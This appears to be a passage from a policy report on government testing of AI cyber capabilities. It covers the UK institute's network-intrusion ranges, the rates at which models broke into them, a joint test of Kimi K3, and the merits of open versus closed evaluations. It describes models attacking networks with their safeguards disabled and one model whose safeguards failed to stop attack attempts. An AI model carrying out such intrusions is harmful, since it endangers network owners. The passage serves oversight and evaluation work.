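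No model completed it until April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now solved the hardest of these so far, Zero Energy.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Best two publicly released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
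| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is much closer to a well-run company network than The Last Ones, which had a route for attackers built into it. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its builders had not intended. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen them do in its earlier ranges.

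Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what they can do but gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could make them do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

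The setup error is the hardest to allow for. If the extra access let the models skip a difficult early step, the results do not show that they could have managed that step. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same access, the error cannot have made the range easy. AISI could resolve this by correcting the error and rerunning the two successful models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its underlying success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The results are strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened but undefended network, and weaker evidence that they can break into one with an alert security team.

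The range took five months to build, but AISI can no longer use it to rank the best models by success alone. AISI can still compare the models' speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Adding defenders would make the range harder again and remove one of the main doubts about the result.

### Testing across borders

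Several governments have tried to test the same model together. The US institute founded an international network of AI safety bodies in November 2024. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists its ten current members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

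For the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers agreed to test the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is a problem for any government that wants to rely on another's tests. DARPA imposed common recordings and scoring on speech recognition in the 1980s because of the same problem.

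A larger exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, examined whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers used two open-weight models, ten languages and more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. Everyone tested the same models and categories of harm, but the translators and human reviewers differed by language. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the language model that graded the answers, so an apparent difference in safety could partly be a difference in grading. The testers recommended translations adapted to each culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

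The network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluation. A challenge organiser can remove many of these differences by running every system on the organiser's own servers with the same settings, as NIST plans to do in its text challenge. Governments testing together would have to let one of them run all the tests, or at least share the exact software and prompts.

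Two of the network's members, UK AISI and CAISI, cooperated more closely in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' programs. A model has to develop a working attack from each flaw it is given, with credit for intermediate steps.

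Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the end of June. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

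The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its developer planned to release the weights within days, so even a modest success rate mattered. Kimi K3 succeeded completely in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a weakly defended network but not how reliably, since that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

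The institutes published these results a week after Moonshot released the model. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Their joint report does not break the results down by country, so readers cannot tell whether British and American testers would have reached the same scores independently.

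### Open contests and closed tests

In Britain, as in the United States, a part of government other than the AI safety body runs the open contests on detecting AI-made content. The Home Office leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which began in 2024. At a four-day event in early 2026, hosted by Microsoft, more than 350 participants had to judge whether recordings were real, fake or partly manipulated, in scenarios that included election security and organised crime. NIST has left such mixed cases out of its pilots, but police and election officials are likely to meet many of them.

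The greatest advantage of an open contest is that it brings in methods the organiser would not have thought of. In NIST's text pilot, one detector classified GPT-4's summaries as human writing, while another caught nearly all of them. A government laboratory that had tested GPT-4 with only the weaker detector would have drawn the wrong conclusion. DARPA's contest benefited in the same way, as its seven finalists together found more flaws than any one of them did.

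Outsiders can also check the results of an open contest. Anyone can download ExploitBench and repeat the published tests of Kimi K3 once the model's weights are available, but only AISI can repeat the test on the Zero Energy range. AISI itself published a technical report on the range and disclosed the setup error, but readers have to trust that it found every such error.

Low participation is a weakness of open contests. Only 13 teams submitted to NIST's text pilot. A developer with a powerful unreleased model has little reason to enter a public contest and risk a poor ranking. Contests are also slow. The dry run for NIST's second text challenge slipped by about eight months, during which several generations of models appeared.

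Direct testing gives a government access that ordinary contestants would not get. In November, AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, before OpenAI released it. Testers also have good reason to keep some tasks secret. Giving hundreds of teams realistic tasks on attacking power stations or making pathogens would spread dangerous knowledge, and the organiser would collect more of it in the entries. The tasks could also end up in the training data of later models.

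But a government that tests in private can also withhold inconvenient results. The halt in June 2026 shows how easily officials can stop publication, and CAISI's leadership and agreements have proved insecure too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that in May the Commerce Department took down web pages about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Access isn't guaranteed either, because the June order makes developers' participation voluntary. A public contest is harder to suppress once teams have entered, because they know their own results and can usually publish them.

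Governments could get some of both advantages by publishing closed tests once they are no longer useful for ranking the best models. The Last Ones is a good candidate. An open-weight model has already solved it, and attackers would learn little from a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. If AISI released it, outside teams could look for setup errors and try to get better results from older models, which would show how close AISI's testers had come to the models' limits.
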